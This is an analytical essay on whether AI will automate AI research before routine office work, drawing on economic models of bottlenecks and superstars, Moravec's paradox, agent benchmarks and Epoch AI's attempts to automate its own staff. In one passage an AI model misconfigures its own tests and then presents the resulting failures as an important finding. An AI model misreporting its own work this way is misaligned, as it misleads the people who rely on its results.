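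Sprinting is an extreme example. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and slower runners can't combine their efforts to beat him. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so even the best plumber can't serve a large market. In American data that Epoch AI compiled, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

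Anson Ho, who applied Rosen's idea to AI labs for Epoch AI, gives the example of a lab with enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher learns something useful from two. Hiring another very good researcher doesn't help much, because they would learn the same two things and the lab would still need the star to learn the third.

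Suppose very good researchers earn $1 million and the third result is worth $99 million to the lab. The lab could then pay the star up to $100 million before it would be better off hiring a very good researcher. If rival labs want the star too, it may have to pay that much, a hundred times what a very good researcher earns, even though the star learns only one and a half times as much.

Pay is therefore poor evidence of how much more a star produces, but that doesn't mean the gap is small. Ho notes that nobody has a good way to measure researcher quality, and that if several skills multiply together, as Shockley thought, real differences in output could be large too. In the economy as a whole, the highest salaries also don't go to the cleverest people. Kording and Marinescu cite a study in which average cognitive ability fell slightly as earnings rose among the top 3% of earners.

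The superstar effect would also apply to an AI. An AI that could learn four things from the ten experiments would be worth more to the lab than the star, perhaps by another $99 million. If it could learn only the same two things as the very good researcher, a thousand copies of it couldn't replace the star. So a small advantage over the best people could be worth a great deal of money, but an AI slightly worse than them may be worth no more than an ordinary researcher's salary.

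### What more machine intelligence would add

Differences between human researchers are a poor guide to what a lab would gain by adding machine intelligence. A more able researcher is usually at least competent at every part of the job, while an AI may be superhuman at some parts and useless at others. Doubling the number of AI researchers also doesn't double the number of chips a lab has for experiments.

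The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model of this problem. The gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest. For a project with *N* equally important tasks, where *x*₁ is the output of the first task, *x*₂ the output of the second and so on, the rate of progress is proportional to

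[(*x*₁^θ + *x*₂^θ + … + *x*ₙ^θ) / *N*]^(1/θ)

The number θ measures the strength of bottlenecks. Jones assumes it is negative, and the further it is below zero, the more the slowest tasks matter. When θ is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is also used to average speeds over equal distances. A driver who covers the first half of a journey at 50 km/h can't average more than 100 km/h, however fast they cover the second half.

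Suppose a research project takes ten months, five spent writing code and five running experiments. If an AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half months, and the lab can complete about 1.8 times as many projects a year. Even if the AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes five months, so faster coding can at most double the lab's output.

The lab may be able to do better by spending the money it used to spend on coding on more chips. If this doubles its chips and halves the time that experiments take, the project takes two and a half months and output quadruples. Jones's model allows for such shifts in spending. But some experiments would be hard to speed up this way, because each one depends on the result of the one before.

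In Jones's example, θ is −1, and a third of the research budget currently goes on machines, buildings and materials and the rest on people. The table shows the greatest possible increase in the rate of progress if machines became infinitely productive at every task they do.

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Maximum increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
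| A quarter | 4 times |
| Half | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

An AI that does half of researchers' tasks can never speed up progress more than ninefold, however intelligent it becomes. Taking over 90% of the tasks raises the limit to 225-fold. Doing more of the job matters much more than doing part of it better, which counts against the idea that brilliant reasoning alone would make an AI researcher extremely valuable.

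The limits are also generous, since they assume that every machine in the laboratory, including microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive. If people kept all their current tasks and AI improved only half of what the machines do, the 2.25 in the first row would fall to 1.44.

How far this applies to AI research depends on θ. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was about −1. But they compared teams made up of different people, not laboratories with different machines.

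Jones thinks bottlenecks are strong, and gives an example from his own field, economics. His computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced millions of times faster. He expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, since thinking is nearly all of the work, but to speed up drug development much less.

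AI research is in between, because testing an idea often requires training a model. An AI with better judgement might need fewer experiments, which would weaken the bottleneck even if each experiment took just as long. Nobody has estimated θ for AI research well enough to settle how much this would help.

Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide it into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, meaning work that people can do remotely. If the sectors complement each other, total output approaches a ceiling as intelligence grows while physical equipment and labour stay fixed. For example, a clever recipe can make food more enjoyable, but no one has found a recipe that makes it ten times more enjoyable.

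They support this with evidence that research is getting harder. Across many fields, the number of researchers has risen while the progress each one makes has fallen. Information technology also added at most about one percentage point to yearly economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, though the cost of computing was halving about every two years.

This evidence fits the idea that returns to intelligence level off, but among other explanations, research may be getting harder because people have already found the easy ideas, in which case a very able researcher could still produce many times what an average one does. The level at which returns flatten also depends on how easily intelligence can substitute for physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu took their baseline value for this from a study of workers and machinery in manufacturing.

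AI research may be partly an exception. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s. They suggest that returns may diminish less when intelligence is used to improve intelligence. Their ceiling also comes from the physical sector, so it limits the value of remote work as a whole and implies little about which remote jobs will be automated first.

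For research to be automated early, returns to ability need only be higher in research than in other remote jobs, and they probably are higher than in most. Once an AI settles every insurance claim correctly, making it more intelligent adds almost nothing, whereas a better idea for an experiment could always be worth more. But low returns to ability can also make a job easier to automate. An AI of modest ability might be good enough to replace a claims clerk, while a mediocre AI researcher would waste scarce computing power on poor ideas. High returns to ability therefore favour automating research early only if AI becomes at least as able as the researchers it would replace before it can do the clerk's whole job.

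## Does AI master research before ordinary office work?

An AI lab could replace its researchers before an insurer replaces its claims clerks if AI became excellent at abstract reasoning while still poor at everyday computer work. The tasks that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for machines, so AI could master mathematical proofs before claim forms, even though most people find proofs much harder.

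### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This pattern became known as Moravec's paradox.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) builds on an evolutionary explanation that Ege Erdil gave in 2024. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animal brains extremely good at seeing and moving, but people have done mathematics for only a few thousand years. Because evolution has hardly adapted the brain to mathematics, a machine can surpass us at it without being especially well designed.

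How much people differ at a skill is a clue to whether evolution has tuned it. Almost everyone without a disability can cross a cluttered room about equally well, whereas people differ enormously at mathematics and programming. Where the differences are large, the typical brain is probably far from the best possible, which leaves a lot of room for a machine to do better. On this view, the fiftyfold gaps that Shockley found between scientists suggest both that a good AI researcher would be valuable and that AI could learn research early. Erdil put scientific research among the work that AI would automate early, along with software engineering, management and art that needs no physical skill.

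Schaal turned this idea into an index of how exposed each American occupation is to automation. Three AI models read about 19,000 task descriptions from O\*NET and scored each from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much people differ at the task, how much digital data exists for it, how far it depends on tacit knowledge (know-how that people struggle to put into words), and whether the human brain has a built-in advantage over neural networks. An occupation's exposure is the average score across its tasks, with core tasks counted twice. Management, the sciences, and technical fields such as engineering scored highest, while maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest.

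The ranking mainly separates desk work from physical work, and it doesn't favour research among desk jobs, so it gives little support to the idea that research will be automated early. Leaving out pharmacy technicians, which Schaal suspects the models scored wrongly, the most exposed occupations were online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts, all fairly ordinary remote jobs. Better-paid jobs also tended to need more tacit knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running. The scores come from AI models rating job descriptions, and Schaal acknowledges that the examples in the models' instructions, one of which was debugging software, may have pushed some technical jobs up the list.

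Even where Moravec's paradox holds, the delay between AI learning to reason and learning physical skills may be short. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older system. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, so reasoning did come first. But if physical skills can start to catch up this quickly, office skills might too.

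The paradox is also harder to apply to remote jobs, which need no balance or grip. Some office skills may be old in evolutionary terms, such as recognising what is in a picture, remembering what a colleague promised last month or sensing that a customer is about to lose patience. Others, such as filling in a spreadsheet, are more recent than algebra. So evolution gives some reason to expect AI to be weak at parts of office work, but researchers also need several of these older skills.

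### The skills objection

By 2025 Erdil expected whole jobs to be automated in a different order. He and Matthew Barnett argued in their Epoch AI article on broad automation that most R&D jobs require much more than abstract reasoning. They used that term for purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work, such as writing reports, coding or proving theorems. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and guessed which an AI could do by abstract reasoning alone. The table gives the tasks in shortened form, with O\*NET's rating of how important each is to the job.

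| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases, pesticides and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of diseases and treatments | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses, immunisation methods and drug manufacturing | Yes |
| 78 | Develop new methods and instruments | No |
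| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study animal and human health | No |
| 75 | Publish journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Apply for grants | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate how diseases and parasites arise and spread | No |
| 70 | Use electron microscopes and similar equipment | No |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and others about standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors, teachers and other researchers | Yes |

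Only six of the 14 tasks passed, including only one of the five most important. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex computer use or a person to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work or acting independently over a long period.

An AI that fully replaced researchers would need to operate software through its windows and menus, coordinate with a team, keep a complicated project on track for a long time and run physical experiments. Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI could do all of that, it would probably have already automated a broad range of routine jobs.

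AI can automate a job only once it has every skill the job requires. Suppose AI becomes good enough at research-level reasoning in 2028, at ordinary office software in 2029 and at managing long projects in 2030. A researcher needs all three skills, so AI can't replace researchers before 2030, but in 2029 it can replace a worker who needs only the office software skills.

If research requires every skill that an ordinary job does, at the same level or higher, AI can't master research first. But many ordinary jobs require something that research doesn't. For example, if AI can do research in 2030 but can't calm angry callers well until 2032, it could automate the researcher's job two years before the customer support worker's. The objection therefore applies better to data entry than to customer support. Erdil and Barnett's examples of more common jobs are retail workers, estate agents and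 IT professionals, and only the IT professionals do mostly remote work.

### How much of it applies to AI research?

Much of the table is about laboratory work, which AI researchers don't do. But planning and directing studies, which ties for third in importance, has a close counterpart in AI research. AI researchers also have to decide what to test, how to test it, and what to do if the result makes no sense.

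O\*NET is too vague to show how much else carries over. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "computer and information research scientist", and the first task listed for that job is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything in the field. Epoch AI therefore made a task list specifically for AI research.

The list has six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", includes watching training runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Most of this is closer to the work of a good IT department than to proving a theorem. Other tasks depend on research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Researchers need it to decide, for example, whether to scale up a particular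 recipe for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a large body of data. Epoch AI divided the tasks that depend on taste especially finely because people disagree about them.

Without the laboratory, three of Erdil and Barnett's four requirements still remain. Epoch AI makes a similar point: adapting a small, old language model to a new purpose is a self-contained exercise that suits a benchmark, but the actual job is much more like coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success.

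But AI may not have to do every task on the list. Epoch AI notes that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. AI researchers also write many of their own tools, so they can give an agent text commands where a person would click through menus. An insurance company that relies on old commercial software, and on letters and photographs from its customers, can't rearrange its work around an AI as easily.

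When David Owen interviewed AI researchers for Epoch AI in 2024, they already thought AI was especially likely to speed up coding and debugging. Those are also the parts of research most like ordinary software jobs. If AI learns them first, software developers outside the labs become easier to replace at the same time.

### Success in mathematics and physics

The best evidence that AI's reasoning is ahead of its other skills comes from mathematics. Hall and Myers (2026) note in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is solving extremely complex open problems in the field at a remarkable rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to the newsletter Latent Space. In theoretical physics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. He adds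 that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning an AI with general intelligence but very uneven abilities.

These results support the first half of the argument from ability, that AI has become extraordinarily good at abstract reasoning while other skills lag behind. They are much weaker evidence that AI can do AI research. Other people had already posed these problems, and a mathematical solution doesn't need testing in experiments that occupy a cluster of chips for a week. AI research involves choosing problems, running experiments and doing a good deal of engineering.

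Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee equal skill at engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's capability index for mathematics but scored 164 on the one for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law, chip design and AI research, but judged it bad at software engineering. An AI lab therefore couldn't replace its engineers with a model just because that model was the best at mathematics.

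### Freelance projects and office files

Even AI that can solve open problems in mathematics usually can't handle a freelance design job. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human judges compare each result with the work of the professional who originally did the project.

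新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the index's 240 projects, which span 23 fields and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 would probably do better.

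The main obstacle is quality rather than the price per attempt. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. But a client who gave Fable 5 every project would pay for more than six attempts per success across all the projects. If each attempt used the whole budget, an accepted project would cost about $950, before counting the time to weed out the failures.

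The agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. This fits Moravec's paradox, since listening to music and following fast movement both depend heavily on perception.

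For the same reason, the index is an imperfect measure of office work. Many of its projects involve 3D models, architecture, video or audio, which a claims clerk doesn't need. When GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, it produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. That is a serious failure for an architect's assistant, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could process an insurance claim.

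Tests with emails and spreadsheets are closer to the clerk's job, and agents struggle with some of them too. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (2026) reports on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which models work on projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of scattered emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

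Agents do much better on shorter computer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents are quickly getting better at operating ordinary software, the skill that Erdil and Barnett expected to hold back AI replacements for researchers. This improvement helps agents with both research and office work.

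Together with AI's success in mathematics, these results support the view that AI masters abstract reasoning before everyday computer work. But they don't show that research jobs will be automated before office jobs, because researchers also have to find an important message in a long chat history and keep a project going for weeks. An agent that can't do these things at an insurance company probably can't do them in a lab either.

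Even a high score on such tests would leave some doubt. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index and similar tests use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. In a real job, somebody has to work out what the task is, and the client may change their mind halfway through.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tried to get closer to a real job by testing models on its own staff's work. Early in 2026, Anson Ho gave AI several of his regular tasks, and it failed all of them. One was to analyse data and write an article good enough to publish, which Ho wrote for Epoch AI that models had a 50% chance of managing by late 2028 or early 2029. Another was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and newsletter. The agent got stuck on the footnotes, and Ho gave AI a 50% chance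 of mastering this chore by mid-2028, only about half a year before the analysis and writing.

A larger test followed in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

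In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose work met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against concluding that the models are two thirds of the way to automating the work, since the criteria they met may be the easier ones. If a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

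The models did well at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis and badly at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other AI models. It set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A careful researcher would have noticed the mistake, and being good at mathematics doesn't make up for missing it.

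In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round with newer models. None of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

These results support the sceptics more clearly than the Remote Labor Index does. Much of the work was research, so if reasoning ability were nearly enough for a research job, the models that reason best should have done well at it. Instead they were weak at designing experiments and interpreting results, which are central to the job. The only task that Epoch AI dropped because AI had become good enough at it was making a basic chart, which many office workers also do. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

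Epoch AI's staff don't train leading models, so the test covers a related occupation. But evidence from AI research itself points the same way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a new training method and achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a human-designed method.

AI may soon acquire research judgement, which involves more than one skill. Hall and Myers compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than he had, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also cite broader analyses contending that AI now has better research taste than human experts. If that proves true in AI labs, AI will no longer lack one of the main things that separate a researcher from a brilliant reasoner.

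Some of the remaining weaknesses of AI agents affect both kinds of work. An agent that learned to keep track of scattered information and notice its own mistakes would be more useful to both a lab and an insurer. Which job it could take over first would then depend on what else each one requires. A researcher has to come up with questions that nobody has answered and judge whether a surprising result is real. A claims clerk rarely has to do either, but has to settle thousands of similar cases, and getting the others right doesn't help a customer whose valid claim is refused.

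## Why might research tolerate mistakes that other work cannot?

Research can succeed even when most attempts fail. A lab that tries 100 ideas and finds two that work may have had an excellent year, whereas an insurer that settles 98 of 100 claims correctly still gets two wrong. If AI agents go through a period of being erratic but occasionally brilliant, labs could therefore make good use of them before insurers could.

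### Strong links and weak links

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni contrasted strong-link and weak-link problems in a 2023 essay on his blog, Experimental History. A car engine is a weak-link problem, because great spark plugs are no use if the transmission is broken. Venture capital is a strong-link problem, because a fund can survive many bankruptcies if one of its companies becomes worth a billion dollars.

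How good a practitioner needs to be can vary within the same profession. A patient who needs a wart removed mainly wants to avoid a terrible doctor, but a patient with a terminal illness may need an exceptional one.

Mastroianni considers science a strong-link problem, because good theories last while bad ones such as phlogiston die out. He therefore opposes much of the effort to screen out bad papers and grant proposals, since reviewers also tend to reject the unusual work that might have been the best.

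The economist Hirshleifer described the same two patterns forty years earlier in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). He pointed out that the amount of a public good, such as flood protection, can be set by the smallest or the largest individual contribution, rather than by the sum of all contributions, as economists usually assumed. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the community gets 16 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. The weakest-link rule fits villagers who each maintain one stretch of a sea wall, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch. The best-shot rule tends to apply when there is one very important prize that anyone's effort might win.

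The value of most research falls somewhere between the value of its best idea and the sum of the values of all its ideas, because a lab can often combine several good ideas. Under either measure, a useless idea doesn't reduce the total.

### How far can quantity replace quality?

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

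1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a 2% success rate, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. A pilot run of *CodeScientist* (2025), a system that proposes research ideas and tests them by writing code, matched this rate, with 100 ideas leading to two candidate discoveries that passed an internal review. But *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites work with a much lower rate, in which only 21 of about 5,000 AI-generated ideas led to real innovations. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and reaching 87% would take about 480 attempts.

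In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich note that most organisations looking for an innovation would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 good ones, whereas a manufacturer would rather have 100 good units. They argue that the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well people can tell which are good.

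The table shows how the first three of these interact if quality follows a bell curve. It gives the average quality of the best idea, measured in standard deviations above the steady source's average. The erratic source has the same low average as the weaker source, but its ideas vary one and a half times as much.

| Number of ideas | Steady source | Weaker source | Erratic source |
|---|---|---|---|
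| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 2.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.24 | 3.86 |

If two sources of ideas differ only in their average quality, the weaker one needs about 100 ideas to match the best of the steady source's 10, and more than 2,500 to match the best of its 100. Quantity is therefore an inefficient substitute for quality in this case. It works much better for an erratic source, whose ideas vary more in quality. With ten ideas each, the steady source still produces the better best idea, but with 100 each the erratic source does, even though its typical idea is worse. This is the best case for an AI that is occasionally brilliant, and it depends on the AI's ideas varying more than a person's, not just on the AI having more of them.

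The value of ideas often has a much heavier tail than a bell curve, so extreme values are far more common. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total returns in their samples. They concluded that a technology programme shouldn't be judged harshly for having many failures, though its results still depend a good deal on luck even when it has many projects.

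Suppose the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* times the minimum is 1/*x*^1.5. The top tenth of ideas would then hold about 46% of the total value, close to the bottom of Scherer and Harhoff's range. Going from 10 ideas to 100 would make the best one about 4.6 times as valuable, whereas under the bell curve it would raise the best idea's value by slightly less than one standard deviation.

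Heavy tails also make it easier for a weaker source of ideas to catch up by producing more of them. If each of its ideas were worth half as much as a rival's, it would need about 2.8 times as many to match the rival's best, whether the rival had ten ideas or a thousand. This assumes that the value of the weaker source's ideas has a heavy tail too. An AI that produced only competent variations on known methods could fall further behind as both sides made more attempts, because it would never have the rare idea worth more than all the others.

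### Jobs in which every step has to work

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, put weak-link work into a formula. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because the O-rings, one of its thousands of components, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gives each worker a quality *q*, the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving aside equipment and the size of the firm, expected output is proportional to

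*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

A job with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 37% of the time if any mistake ruins it. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent that seems nearly perfect on short tasks can therefore fail most of the time on long ones. In Kremer's model, adding workers doesn't solve the problem, because he assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

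Marginal Revolution's *Strong and Weak Link Problems and the Value of Peer Review* (2023) treats O-ring production as another name for weak-link production. The two differ slightly because Kremer's O-ring formula multiplies the quality of the steps instead of taking the minimum, so improving any step helps at least a little.

The formula also implies that an unreliable AI hurts careful firms the most. If each step is 99.9% reliable, replacing one worker with an AI that is right 90% of the time reduces the success rate from about 90% to 81%. If each step is only 99% reliable, the same replacement reduces it from 37% to 33%.

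However, mistakes do much less damage if somebody catches them early. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can redo any step that fails. If it checks its work after every step, it finishes the 100-step job in about 101 steps on average. If it checks only at the end and has to start again after any mistake, it needs about 273. So whether a job is a weak-link problem depends on both the job itself and how easily people or machines can detect and undo errors.

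Repeating the whole job can also help. Five runs at 99% reliability per step have about a 90% chance of including a successful one, roughly the same as a single run at 99.9%. This is useful for a computer program, which somebody can test before using, but not for a phone call with an angry customer, who hears every attempt.

In another version of Kremer's model, workers can spot mistakes between stages. The best workers then do the last stages, where a mistake destroys more finished work. Kremer mentions that Rembrandt's assistants painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if their work was good enough. By the same reasoning, an erratic AI is most useful early in a process, for instance in proposing ideas that a person will examine before anyone spends much time or money on them.

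A research project is a chain of steps. Suppose 5% of an agent's ideas are good, and testing one takes 100 steps that must all go right. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, only 1.8% of its projects succeed. At 99.9%, 4.5% would. The less reliable agent therefore needs about two and a half times as many projects for the same number of successes. That is a serious drawback but may be tolerable, so long as the botched projects fail visibly and don't produce false discoveries.

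### When do extra attempts help?

Research can use an unreliable AI in this way only if attempts use few resources, failures do little harm, attempts differ from one another, and somebody can recognise the successes. The arithmetic does not show whether AI research meets these conditions.

Cost and harm are easiest to consider together. Let *V* be the value of a success, *c* the cost of an attempt and *H* the harm that a failure does. An attempt is worth making if

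*p* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

If a good idea is worth $1 million, an attempt costs $5,000 and 2% of attempts succeed, the lab gains on average as long as each failure does less than about $15,300 of damage. If an attempt cost $30,000, it wouldn't be worth making even if failures were harmless. By contrast, if settling an insurance claim correctly is worth $50 and getting it wrong costs $500, an agent has to be right more than about 91% of the time to be worth using, even if it costs nothing to run.

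When attempts are expensive, it is worth discarding bad ideas before trying them, even in a strong-link problem. Max Tabarrok argues otherwise in *A Model of Strong Link Science and Peer Review*. In his model, a project's impact rises very steeply with its quality, so he thinks that even perfectly filtering out the worst half of projects would barely change the average impact. Those projects do contribute almost nothing, but a funder that rejected them could use the money to fund twice as many projects from the better half, which would roughly double the total impact.

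Attempts also have to differ. If an AI's 100 ideas are really ten ideas, each worded in ten slightly different ways, the chance of at least one success at a 2% rate falls from 87% to 18%. This is a real danger, since most of CodeScientist's ideas were very similar. An average success rate can also hide the problem. An AI that always solves 2% of problems and never solves the rest has a 2% success rate, but giving it 100 attempts at the same problem doesn't improve its chances.

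Human groups have a similar problem. In an experiment by Girotra and colleagues, groups whose members first worked alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same time as groups that worked together throughout, and their ideas were better on average. Ideas that built on a previous one were no better than others. The groups were also poor at judging which of their ideas were good, which can waste much of the benefit of having more ideas.

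### Recognising a success

Suppose 2% of ideas are good, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 20 are good and 18 of those pass. But 49 of the 980 bad ideas pass too, so only 18 of the 67 passing ideas, about 27%, are good. Most of the ideas that pass are bad, even though the test is fairly accurate, because bad ideas are so much more common.

Another way to do the calculation is to multiply odds. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses this method for drug discovery. The odds that an idea is good start at 1 to 49, and passing the test multiplies them by 0.9/0.05, or 18. A second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would multiply them by 18 again, and 87% of the ideas that passed both would be good. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 27%. *The Industrialization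 of Research* (2026) warns that when AI checks AI, a replication by a system with the same underlying architecture is more of an echo than an independent test.

Trying more ideas doesn't help either. If a lab generates ideas until one passes a single test, that idea still has only a 27% chance of being good, however many the lab tried. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limits what a model can achieve by retrying until its answer passes a check, however many attempts it makes. On two sets of coding problems, weaker models also produced more wrong answers that passed the tests. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed this link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three sets of coding problems.

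Some tests give a score instead of a pass or fail, so a lab can pick the highest-scoring idea. If quality and scores both follow bell curves, that idea's average quality is the figure in the steady source's column above multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the top-scoring idea out of 100 is on average about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is worse than the idea that is actually best out of 10. With a correlation of 0.6, the lab would need only about 35 ideas to do as well as it did with 100.

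Drug development may show how a field can make vastly more attempts and gain little from them. Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of R&D per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. In their model, when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients can matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates. They suggest that the tests in use became worse at predicting what works in people. This is a hypothesis, and drug development has also become harder for other reasons.

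### Science has weak links too

Many of Mastroianni's readers objected that bad science does damage. In the comments on Experimental History, one cited Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism. Others argued that poor papers make good ones harder to find, and that scientists need sound tools and prior knowledge to make great discoveries.

The last objection is the most important for automation, because it makes research partly a weak-link problem again. If a lab accepted every idea that passed the test above and built a project on three of them, the chance that all three were good would be 2%. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) raises a similar concern about scientists building on published results that may not replicate.

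Bad results aren't always ignored, either. In an editorial on *preclinical data reproducibility for R&D*, Steckler (2015) describes an analysis from the drug company Amgen suggesting that studies that couldn't be reproduced may have influenced their field more than those that could. One possible reason is that leading journals prefer striking findings, and a false finding can easily be more striking than a true one.

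Checking also takes time that people could spend on their own research. In the model in *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015), some low-quality work always survives for this reason. If nobody in a field is finding bad research, the reason may be that nobody is checking. An AI that produces ideas quickly makes the shortage of reviewers worse. If a lab's staff can properly examine only 50 of the ideas that pass its test each year, they will find about 13 good ones, whether the AI supplied 1,000 ideas or 100,000. To benefit from the extra ideas, the lab would need a test that better separates good ideas from bad ones.

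Mastroianni had already answered some of these worries in Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors*, written after an earlier essay against peer review. He said there is already an onslaught of terrible papers, and people learn to ignore them like junk mail. A later reply in the comments, apparently also his, separates understanding the world, a strong-link problem, from making sure everyone believes the right things, a weak-link problem. On this view, the Wakefield paper was a failure of science communication.

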